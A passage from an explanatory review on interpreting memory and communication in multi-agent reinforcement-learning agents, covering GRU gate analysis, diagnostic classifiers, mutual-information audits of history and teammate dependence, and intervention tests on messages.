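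Speech may also be an especially easy case for doing without a reset gate. It changes slowly compared with the 10-millisecond steps, so the recent past is nearly always useful. Ravanelli and colleagues expect the reset gate to matter more when a sequence changes abruptly, for example when one text ends and an unrelated one begins. In Surviving, a similar change occurs whenever an agent eats food that another agent remembers, because new food then appears somewhere else. A foraging agent might therefore benefit more from a reset gate than a speech recogniser does.

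### Gates in reinforcement learning

*Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers some support for that possibility. It uses tasks where an agent has to replace old information with new. Agents with a GRU or an LSTM did significantly better than agents with a plain recurrent layer, which has no gates. The LSTM, whose forget gate is separate from the gate that admits new content, also did better than the GRU when task length changed. But the plain layer lacks both an update gate and a reset gate, so the comparison can't show which of them helped. Testing the reset gate would have required an agent with only an update gate, like the simplified speech recogniser.

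Wang and colleagues removed the learning instead of the gates. They gave GRUs random weights, including the weights that compute the gates, and never changed them. Only the layers around the GRU learned. The agents acted alone in partially observable tasks, and the results were surprisingly close to those of agents with trained GRUs:

| Tasks | Return with a frozen GRU, as a share of the return with a trained GRU |
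|---|---|
| 18 settings of games and control problems that need memory | 89% |
| 7 settings of simulated robot control, with positions or velocities hidden | 92% |
| 4 games played from images | 95% |

In a separate test, the agent saw a single bit at the start of an episode and had to report it at the end. Both kinds of GRU reported it correctly every time when the delay was 128 steps.

The gate values of a frozen GRU still change from step to step, because its inputs and hidden state do. An agent can therefore have varying gate values and make good use of memory even though training never adjusted the gates' weights. A researcher who plotted one of these gates during an interesting moment might see its value rise and read meaning into the change.

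Averaging over all units makes this mistake less likely. If the random weights are as likely to be negative as positive, about as many gates fall as rise, and the mean of a large layer stays near 0.5. Training therefore probably shaped the rapid rise in agent 0's mean reset gate, though not necessarily to regulate reliance on memory. Running the staged encounter with a frozen GRU in place of the trained one would show how much the mean moves when the gates are untrained.

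### Saturated gates in an arithmetic network

Looking at individual gates instead of their mean removes one ambiguity but leaves others. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema tried this on a GRU with only 15 units in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure* (2017). The network reads arithmetic expressions such as "( ten minus ( five plus three ) )" one symbol at a time, and a linear layer then predicts the answer, which here is 2. They trained 20 such networks and analysed the best.

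They measured how often each gate was saturated, meaning below 0.1 or above 0.9. A saturated gate is almost fully closed or open, so its effect should be easier to describe than that of a gate at 0.5. They plotted each gate as a point, with the share of time it spent below 0.1 on one axis and the share above 0.9 on the other.

Most update gates saturated in only one direction. A few units had update gates near 1 much of the time, so they mostly kept their old values. Several reset gates were near 0 for a considerable share of the time, and one behaved differently depending on the length of the expression. Hupkes and colleagues call such results "not easy to interpret", but say they might indicate what roles individual units play.

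The reset and update gates have to be read together because, according to Hupkes and colleagues, a unit ignores its past only when both its gates are near 0. Separate saturation rates don't show how often that happens. If each gate is near 0 60% of the time, both could be near 0 together anywhere from 20% to 60% of the time. Their GRU also scales the old values before mixing them across units, so a unit with both gates near 0 can still receive old values from other units through its candidate state.

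They also object more broadly to inspecting units one at a time. A network can spread one piece of information over many units, or use one unit for several purposes, and a plot of single units would miss both. A person also can't look through the plots for thousands of expressions. This was already difficult with 15 units, and the networks in multi-agent systems are usually much larger.

### Testing what the hidden state contains

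Hupkes and colleagues therefore examined the network's memory instead of its gates. They compared two strategies the network might use. In the recursive strategy, it works out each bracket separately and stores the earlier results until it needs them. In the cumulative strategy, it keeps a running total for the whole expression and a record of whether to add or subtract the next number.

The strategies require the network to hold different numbers in memory. Just after reading the 3 in 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), the network should hold the value of the current bracket, 2 − 3 = −1, if it uses the recursive strategy, and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 if it uses the cumulative one.

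For each strategy, they trained a diagnostic classifier, a simple linear model that uses the hidden state at every step to predict the number that strategy requires. If the predictions are accurate on new expressions, the hidden state contains that number in an easily readable form. On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the predictions correlated with the required values at 0.95 for the cumulative strategy and 0.52 for the recursive one. A classifier that predicted whether to add or subtract was right 93% of the time on expressions of this length.

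The correlation of 0.52 doesn't necessarily mean that the network sometimes also followed the recursive strategy. The two strategies require the same number at some steps, such as after the first number and at the end of the expression, so a network that only kept a running total would still show some correlation with the recursive values.

The cumulative strategy did not fit perfectly either. The predicted total changed smoothly, whereas the true running total jumps at each number and stays constant in between. Predictions were also poor for expressions whose brackets nest towards the right, although these should be easy with that strategy. Hupkes and colleagues conclude that the network approximates the cumulative strategy and would be better described as integrating numbers more gradually.

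Even so, this result is much more specific than the saturation plots. It distinguished between two explicit hypotheses using measurements that could have favored the other one. But it is evidence only about what memory contains, and a network may store information it never uses. Testing whether the network uses the running total would require changing the part of the hidden state that encodes it and checking whether the answer changes to match, or a similar intervention.

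Hupkes and colleagues warn against simply applying the same method to gates. The hidden state feeds directly into a linear output layer, so it makes sense to look for information that a linear classifier can read. Gate values affect the network only after a multiplication and a squashing function, so a classifier for gates would probably have to be nonlinear. But a more powerful classifier might compute a feature from the gate values even if the network never does, and high accuracy would then partly reflect the classifier's own abilities.

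### What HGRN's curve supports

Agent 0's mean reset gate rose between times 2 and 4, which means that the gates admitting old memory to the candidate hidden state opened further on average. This does not establish that more old memory reached the new hidden state, let alone the decision.

The mean reset gate value can rise while less memory enters the candidate. Suppose one unit has an old state of 0.8 and another has an old state of 0. If the first unit's gate falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second's rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.5. But the old memory passing through the gates falls from 0.40 to 0.08, because opening the second unit's gate adds nothing when its old state is 0. To rule this out, a researcher would need every unit's reset gate and old state, along with the recurrent weights.

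The most obvious omission is the update gate. In another invented example, the unit from the first table has a recurrent weight of 1 and an old state of 0.8 at both times, while its reset gate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The effect of erasing memory depends on what the update gate does meanwhile.

| Update gate, time 2 to time 4 | Effect of memory at time 2 | Effect of memory at time 4 |
|---|---|---|
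| Rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Stays at 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

The same reset-gate curve could therefore accompany a large increase in reliance on memory, a small increase or a decrease. If HGRN's gates moved together as they did in the speech recogniser, the first row would be the best guess, and the reading would be right about the direction of the change. But the speech result comes from one network and a very different task. Ye and colleagues also write the GRU only as a function of its input and old state, without its internal equations. A published update-gate curve would need to include those equations, since papers differ on what a high value means.

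These values would settle how much the hidden state depends on memory. The decision requires one more step, which HGRN's design makes fairly easy. Its last layer is linear, so if erasing memory changes unit $k$ of the new hidden state by $\Delta_k$, the gap between the Q-values for north and east changes by

$$\sum_k \big(w_{\text{north},k} - w_{\text{east},k}\big)\,\Delta_k$$

where the $w$s are the output weights. Agents trained without a GRU earned less reward in all the games, which shows that memory is useful overall but leaves this gap at time 4 unknown.

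Erasing the whole hidden state is an imperfect test of the reading because it removes everything agent 0 had stored, including what it saw before it met another agent, and an empty memory is normal only at the start of an episode. Ye and colleagues staged the path, so they could run it again without agents 1 and 2 and insert the hidden state from that run into the original run at time 4. Agent 0 would then have an ordinary kind of memory that lacks only the neighbours' information. If its preferred action changed, that would show the agent had relied on this information.

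A separate test of the claim about storage could use two linear classifiers, both trained on many encounters to predict the location of food that only a neighbour has seen. One would use agent 0's hidden state, and the other would use the GRU's current input. If the first were clearly more accurate, the hidden state would contain information from earlier messages that the current ones no longer provide.

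Holding the reset gate at its time 2 values, as suggested earlier, would test only whether the gate's rise changed how the agent used its memory. If the Q-values at time 4 barely changed, the rise would have been incidental, even if swapping the hidden state showed that agent 0 was using its memory to choose a direction.

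## Whether trained agents use history and teammates' information at all

HGRN's reset-gate curve can't show whether memory affected agent 0's decision. For many other trained agents, researchers have tested the more basic question of whether actions depend on history or teammates' information at all. The broadest test is the audit by Tessera and colleagues, which covers 37 scenarios from popular multi-agent benchmarks. They trained agents with two standard algorithms, IPPO and MAPPO, which differ mainly in whether the critic receives one agent's information or the whole team's. For each algorithm, they trained policies with and without a GRU, using ten random seeds.

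### Measuring dependence on history

The audit's main tool is conditional mutual information. It measures how much better someone could predict one thing by learning a second, if they already know a third. For memory, Tessera and colleagues call it History–Action Relevance (HAR):

$$\mathrm{HAR} = I(H_t;\,A_t \mid O_t)$$

Here $H_t$ is the agent's history (the hidden state, if the policy is recurrent), $A_t$ its action and $O_t$ its current observation. Dividing HAR by the uncertainty about the action given only the observation yields a value between 0 and 1.

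Small values of normalised HAR can correspond to a visible tendency in behaviour. For example, a forager with no food in view may be equally likely to have last seen food to the north or to the east. If it always heads for the remembered food, its history removes all the uncertainty about its action, and normalised HAR is 1. If it heads there 75% of the time, the value is 0.19, and at 63% it is about 0.05.

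Estimates of dependence from limited data are often above zero even when two things are unrelated. To correct for this, Tessera and colleagues shuffled each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measure. Shuffling preserves how often the agent takes each action but removes the actions' dependence on what came before. They counted a dependence as real if the original estimate exceeded the average for the shuffled data. This test is weak because an estimate would pass about half the time even with no real dependence. They also took the highest value across agents and training set-ups, which makes passing even easier.

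### Memory without a gain in reward

History was statistically associated with actions in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the reward significantly in only 16 of them (43%). The results differ sharply between benchmarks. The last column of the table covers teammates' information.

| Benchmark | Task | Memory raises reward | Teammate's information helps predict actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Simple movement and signalling games | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
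| SMAX V1 | Combat between squads | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | Combat with more varied starts | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | Several agents control one robot body | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | Cooperative card game | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | Cooking with everything visible | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | Cooking with hidden information | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In Hanabi, recurrent policies scored only 0.28 points more than policies without memory, out of a maximum of 25, and the difference was not significant. This is the most surprising case because players see their partner's cards but not their own, and have to work out what they hold from the partner's hints, so remembering old hints should help.

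*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* also found nearly identical scores in Hanabi with and without memory, and concludes that agents can solve this version of the game with no notion of history. Tessera and colleagues write more cautiously that the two algorithms failed to make good use of recurrent networks. Both explanations fit the scores, but the earlier study also reports that the agents observed the entire discard pile, not just its top card. This favours the earlier study's explanation, because the agents could see part of the history they would otherwise have had to remember.

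Hanabi also shows why it matters to condition on the current observation. In the earlier study, the hidden state's mutual information with the action was 32% of the maximum, without conditioning. In the audit, normalised HAR was about 0.05. The two figures use different scales and come from different training runs, but the gap is expected because a GRU's hidden state also encodes what the agent sees now, so much of its connection with the action may be unrelated to the past.

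In one Overcooked V2 kitchen, the median reward was 31 points higher with memory. The difference was not significant, but that doesn't prove that history is useless, especially with only ten seeds. In other scenarios, memory seems to have made training harder. With a simulated four-legged robot in MaBrax, recurrent policies scored about 1,000 points lower than policies without memory, even though a recurrent network could in principle learn to ignore its past.

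The results still matter for anyone interpreting gates, because even a correct reading of a reset gate as "the agent is using its memory" would not show that the agent needed to remember anything. Suppose a forager can reach food by two equally good routes and always takes the one it took last time. Its memory determines which route it takes, and erasing that memory would show this, but a forager that chose at random would eat just as well.

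### What the estimates give for agents without memory

Policies without memory provide a stricter check on HAR than shuffling does. Such a policy computes its action probabilities from the current observation alone. Once that observation is known, earlier ones can't improve predictions of its action, so the true HAR is exactly zero.

The audit's estimates for policies without memory are often well above zero. In four of the five Overcooked V1 kitchens they are between 0.14 and 0.17, higher than for the recurrent policies in the same kitchens. For the four-legged robot trained with IPPO, the estimate is 0.46 without memory and 0.02 with it. The comparison is rough because the audit represents history by a window of past observations, instead of a hidden state, when a policy has no memory. But the estimates for policies without memory must be estimation errors.

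This probably happens because the estimator needs to compare moments with the same current observation, but in a rich environment it finds only moments with similar ones. Past observations then help identify the exact current observation, so they appear to help predict the action. Shuffling doesn't reveal this error because it also breaks the link between the current observation and the action.

The finding that all 37 scenarios show history dependence is therefore less secure than the count of 16, which is based on rewards. It may well be true of the recurrent policies, since a trained GRU's memory usually has some effect on actions. Results from two Overcooked V2 kitchens are better evidence that memory can affect actions without improving rewards. With MAPPO, HAR was 0.43 with memory and 0.24 without it in one kitchen, and 0.36 with memory and 0.20 without it in the other. The median reward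 was slightly lower with memory in both kitchens.

Tessera and colleagues caution that their measures show statistical dependence, not causation. Memory can also causally affect an action when HAR is zero. Suppose a forager's memory holds the location of food that is now in view. The network might take the location from memory, in which case erasing the memory would change its action, but HAR would be zero because the current observation contains the same information.

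Two studies of single agents show that an intervention can settle such cases. *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026) tests a recurrent policy that defends a goal in robot air hockey while the tracking system sometimes loses the puck. Resetting the policy's memory at the start of each 400-millisecond gap cut its save rate from 96.0% to 50.2%. Because the reset came exactly when current observations stopped being enough, the drop shows that the policy used its memory to defend the goal while the puck was untracked.

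*MemJev* (2026) reports both kinds of check for a system that uses visual memory to choose subgoals. Clearing the trained system's memory at every decision and rebuilding it from the last eight frames lowered success from 57.3% to 26.8%. A version trained without the memory reached 38.2%, presumably because it had learned to compensate. The trained system therefore relied on its memory more than the 38.2% result alone would suggest.

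### Success by convention

Agents that train together can also succeed while hardly using their observations. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* shows this with a four-agent Prediction Game. At each step, each agent sees its two neighbours' previous actions, chooses an action and predicts what every other agent will do. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions.

The experiment included "blind" agents, which received no observations. The table gives the mean rewards for teams that trained together, and for the same teams after the researchers replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow fixed rules.

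| Team | Recurrent | No memory | Recurrent, blind | No memory, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained together | 9.97 | 9.59 | 8.94 | 9.23 |
| Two partners replaced | 4.80 | 4.04 | 4.57 | 4.62 |

Agents with neither sight nor memory earned only 7% less than agents with both. Their network receives the same input at every step, so it can only repeat the same action probabilities. This works if every agent settles on a habitual action during training, because each can then learn the others' habits from the reward alone. The agents that could see apparently relied mostly on habits too, since their actions shared little information with their observations or hidden states. When two partners' habits changed, all four types of agent lost about half their reward.

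A plot of an agent's gates or attention weights could look meaningful even if the agent could act the same way without its observations.

The result changed when agents trained from the start with two partners that followed fixed cycles. Memory now raised the reward, and blind agents failed. The agents' actions also shared much more information with their observations and hidden states. The same kind of network learned to use its observations because acting from habit was no longer enough.

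For example, one partner with four available actions repeats the sequence 2, 2, 3, 3, 0, 0, 1, 1. An agent that has just seen a 3 can't tell from that action alone whether the next will be another 3 or a 0. With memory, it can keep track of whether it has seen one 3 or two.

The agent may not need to remember even that much. In the study's formula, the random start of an episode determines the partner's first action, but the changes always fall on the same time steps. If the partner keeps the same cycle length in every episode, an agent that counts steps and sees the partner's last action can predict the next one perfectly. The higher reward shows that memory was useful, but not whether it held a record of the partner's behaviour or only a count of time steps. Giving an agent the hidden state from a different time step, with its observation unchanged, would help distinguish the two.

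### Memory kept in the agent's position

In Hanabi, the discard pile preserves information that players might otherwise have to remember. Agents can also create such records themselves. In *On Memory Mechanism in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Asher and colleagues (2019) call this state-based bookkeeping and explain it with a small game.

A mover starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach one of four targets, at positions 11 to 14. It can move up to five positions per step but doesn't know which target is correct. A speaker knows the target but can send only one token per step, A or B. Identifying one of four targets therefore takes two tokens, so the mover seems to need to remember the first token until the second arrives.

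Zhou and colleagues found a policy that needs no memory. The mover goes to position 4 if the first token is A and to position 5 if it is B. Its next move depends only on where it is and which token it receives:

| Tokens | Position after first move | After second move | After third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| A, B | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| B, A | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| B, B | 5 | 10 | 14 |

The third move is always four positions to the right and requires no further token. Since even the nearest target is three moves away, no policy with memory could be faster. (The speaker does need memory, because it sees the same target at every step and has to send the tokens in order.)

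The first token matters a great deal here, yet most tests of memory would miss it. If the mover had a GRU, retraining it without one would not lower its reward. HAR would be zero, because the current observation includes the position. If the mover followed this policy, erasing the hidden state would change nothing, and the reset gate could take any value. Cutting the link to the speaker before the second token would not remove the first token's effect. Shifting the mover from position 4 to position 5 after the first token would reveal that its position records that token. If the next token is A, the mover then goes to 9 and then 13, instead of 7 and then 11.

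This makes the audit's results harder to interpret, because when policies with and without memory earn the same reward, the task may not depend on the past, or the agents may be storing the relevant history somewhere they can observe it. Zhou and colleagues suggest preventing such storage by adding randomness to the agents' movements. If a move sometimes landed one position off, the mover could no longer rely on the difference between positions 4 and 5.

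Ye and colleagues chose Agent 0's moves during the staged encounter, so it could not have stored a message in its position. A forager that moves freely could store one by taking a few steps north after hearing about food there. Its new surroundings could then be enough to keep it going north, even with an empty hidden state.

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea with single agents that had no recurrent memory. The agents searched a 13-by-13 grid for a goal. When the shortest path was visible, a simple agent with 16 learned weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. In another version, agents left a fading trail as they moved, which also let a smaller agent match or outperform a larger one without a trail. The reward did not encourage them to leave or follow trails.

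However, Martin and colleagues measured capacity by the number of weights, not by how much information an agent could carry from one step to the next. Among the simple agents, those with more weights also had a wider view. The experiments show that traces in the environment can make up for a smaller network, but they don't show that traces can replace a GRU's memory.

### Teammates' information

For information held by teammates, Tessera and colleagues use a measure called Private Information Flow (PIF). It asks how much agent $i$'s history and observation add to a prediction of agent $j$'s action when agent $j$'s own history and observation are already known:

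$$\mathrm{PIF}_{i\to j} = I\big(\tau^i_{t-1}, O^i_t;\; A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1}, O^j_t\big)$$

Here $\tau_{t-1}$ is an agent's record of past observations and actions. PIF exceeded the shuffled baseline in 26 of the 37 scenarios (70%). The share of kitchens that passed rose from 20% in the first version of Overcooked to 82% in the second, which is encouraging because the designers of the second version deliberately hid information from some of the cooks.

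But the exact value of PIF should be zero in all these scenarios. The agents act separately, so agent $j$'s action probabilities depend only on its own hidden state and observation, which already include anything it learned from agent $i$ by watching it or receiving a message. The positive estimates must come from the same difficulty of conditioning that affects HAR. They may still contain a useful signal. If one cook can see the recipe and another has to infer it from the first cook's behaviour, the estimator may extract the recipe more easily from the first cook's observation than from the second cook's hidden state. Even then, PIF would not show how the second cook came to know the recipe, or whether changing the first cook's information would change the second cook's action.

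### Informative messages and messages that agents use

Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, where a message is related to what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes what the receiver does. Their agents played matrix games, in which two players each choose an action and a table gives their rewards. Both agents could see the tables, which changed every round, and they exchanged messages before acting.

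The messages helped predict the sender's next action, but substituting other messages hardly changed the receiver's action probabilities. With two actions per player, the measured influence was within 2% of its minimum in 89.3% of test games. The share rose to 97.9% with four actions and 99.9% with eight.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents and replaced each message with a random one, so nothing an agent sent could reach its partner. In the smallest games, the mutual information between an agent's message and its own action was 0.198, compared with 0.202 when the real messages got through, and the rewards were about the same. The link between an agent's messages and its actions therefore did not arise because it helped either agent.

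The mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions arose from the network's design. The same hidden layers produced both, and they learned to separate situations that call for different actions, so any message computed from them tends to reflect the coming action. When Lowe and colleagues used separate networks for messages and actions, the mutual information fell to 0.028. Listeners had little reason to use the messages anyway, because they could predict the other player's action almost as well from the reward tables.

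HGRN's messages are informative because they encode what each agent sees. Agent 1's message could therefore contain the location of food whether or not agent 0 used that information. An attention weight shows only how the message was weighted in a sum, although it may seem closer to evidence of use because it describes the receiving side.

In *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025), an agent appears to respond to its teammate's messages, but those messages may have little effect on success. In a grid game with two agents, the second moved right 38% of the time after message 0 and 29% of the time after message 1. The difference might come from the messages themselves or from the situations in which the first agent sends them. When the researchers replaced every message with 0, success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6%, and from 31.9% to 30.3% in a harder version where agents could see only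 part of the grid. The study concludes that the agents actively use the messages, but drops this small are weak support unless the number of test episodes was very large.

Larger drops in performance also need careful interpretation because, as Lowe and colleagues warn, messages set to zero are an unfamiliar input. *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026) reduces this problem by swapping real messages between agents that plan paths through mazes. It reports that success fell when each agent received messages meant for another, which suggests that the agents used information in the messages about their own surroundings.

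How much agents depend on messages can also vary between tasks under the same training method. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) trains policies with messages inside a learned simulation, then removes the messages when the agents act. The reward did not drop when four agents controlled a simulated ant, but it fell from 2,527 to 982 on another body, HalfCheetah. The study notes that testing whether a task requires messages would involve training a model without any, which it did not do.
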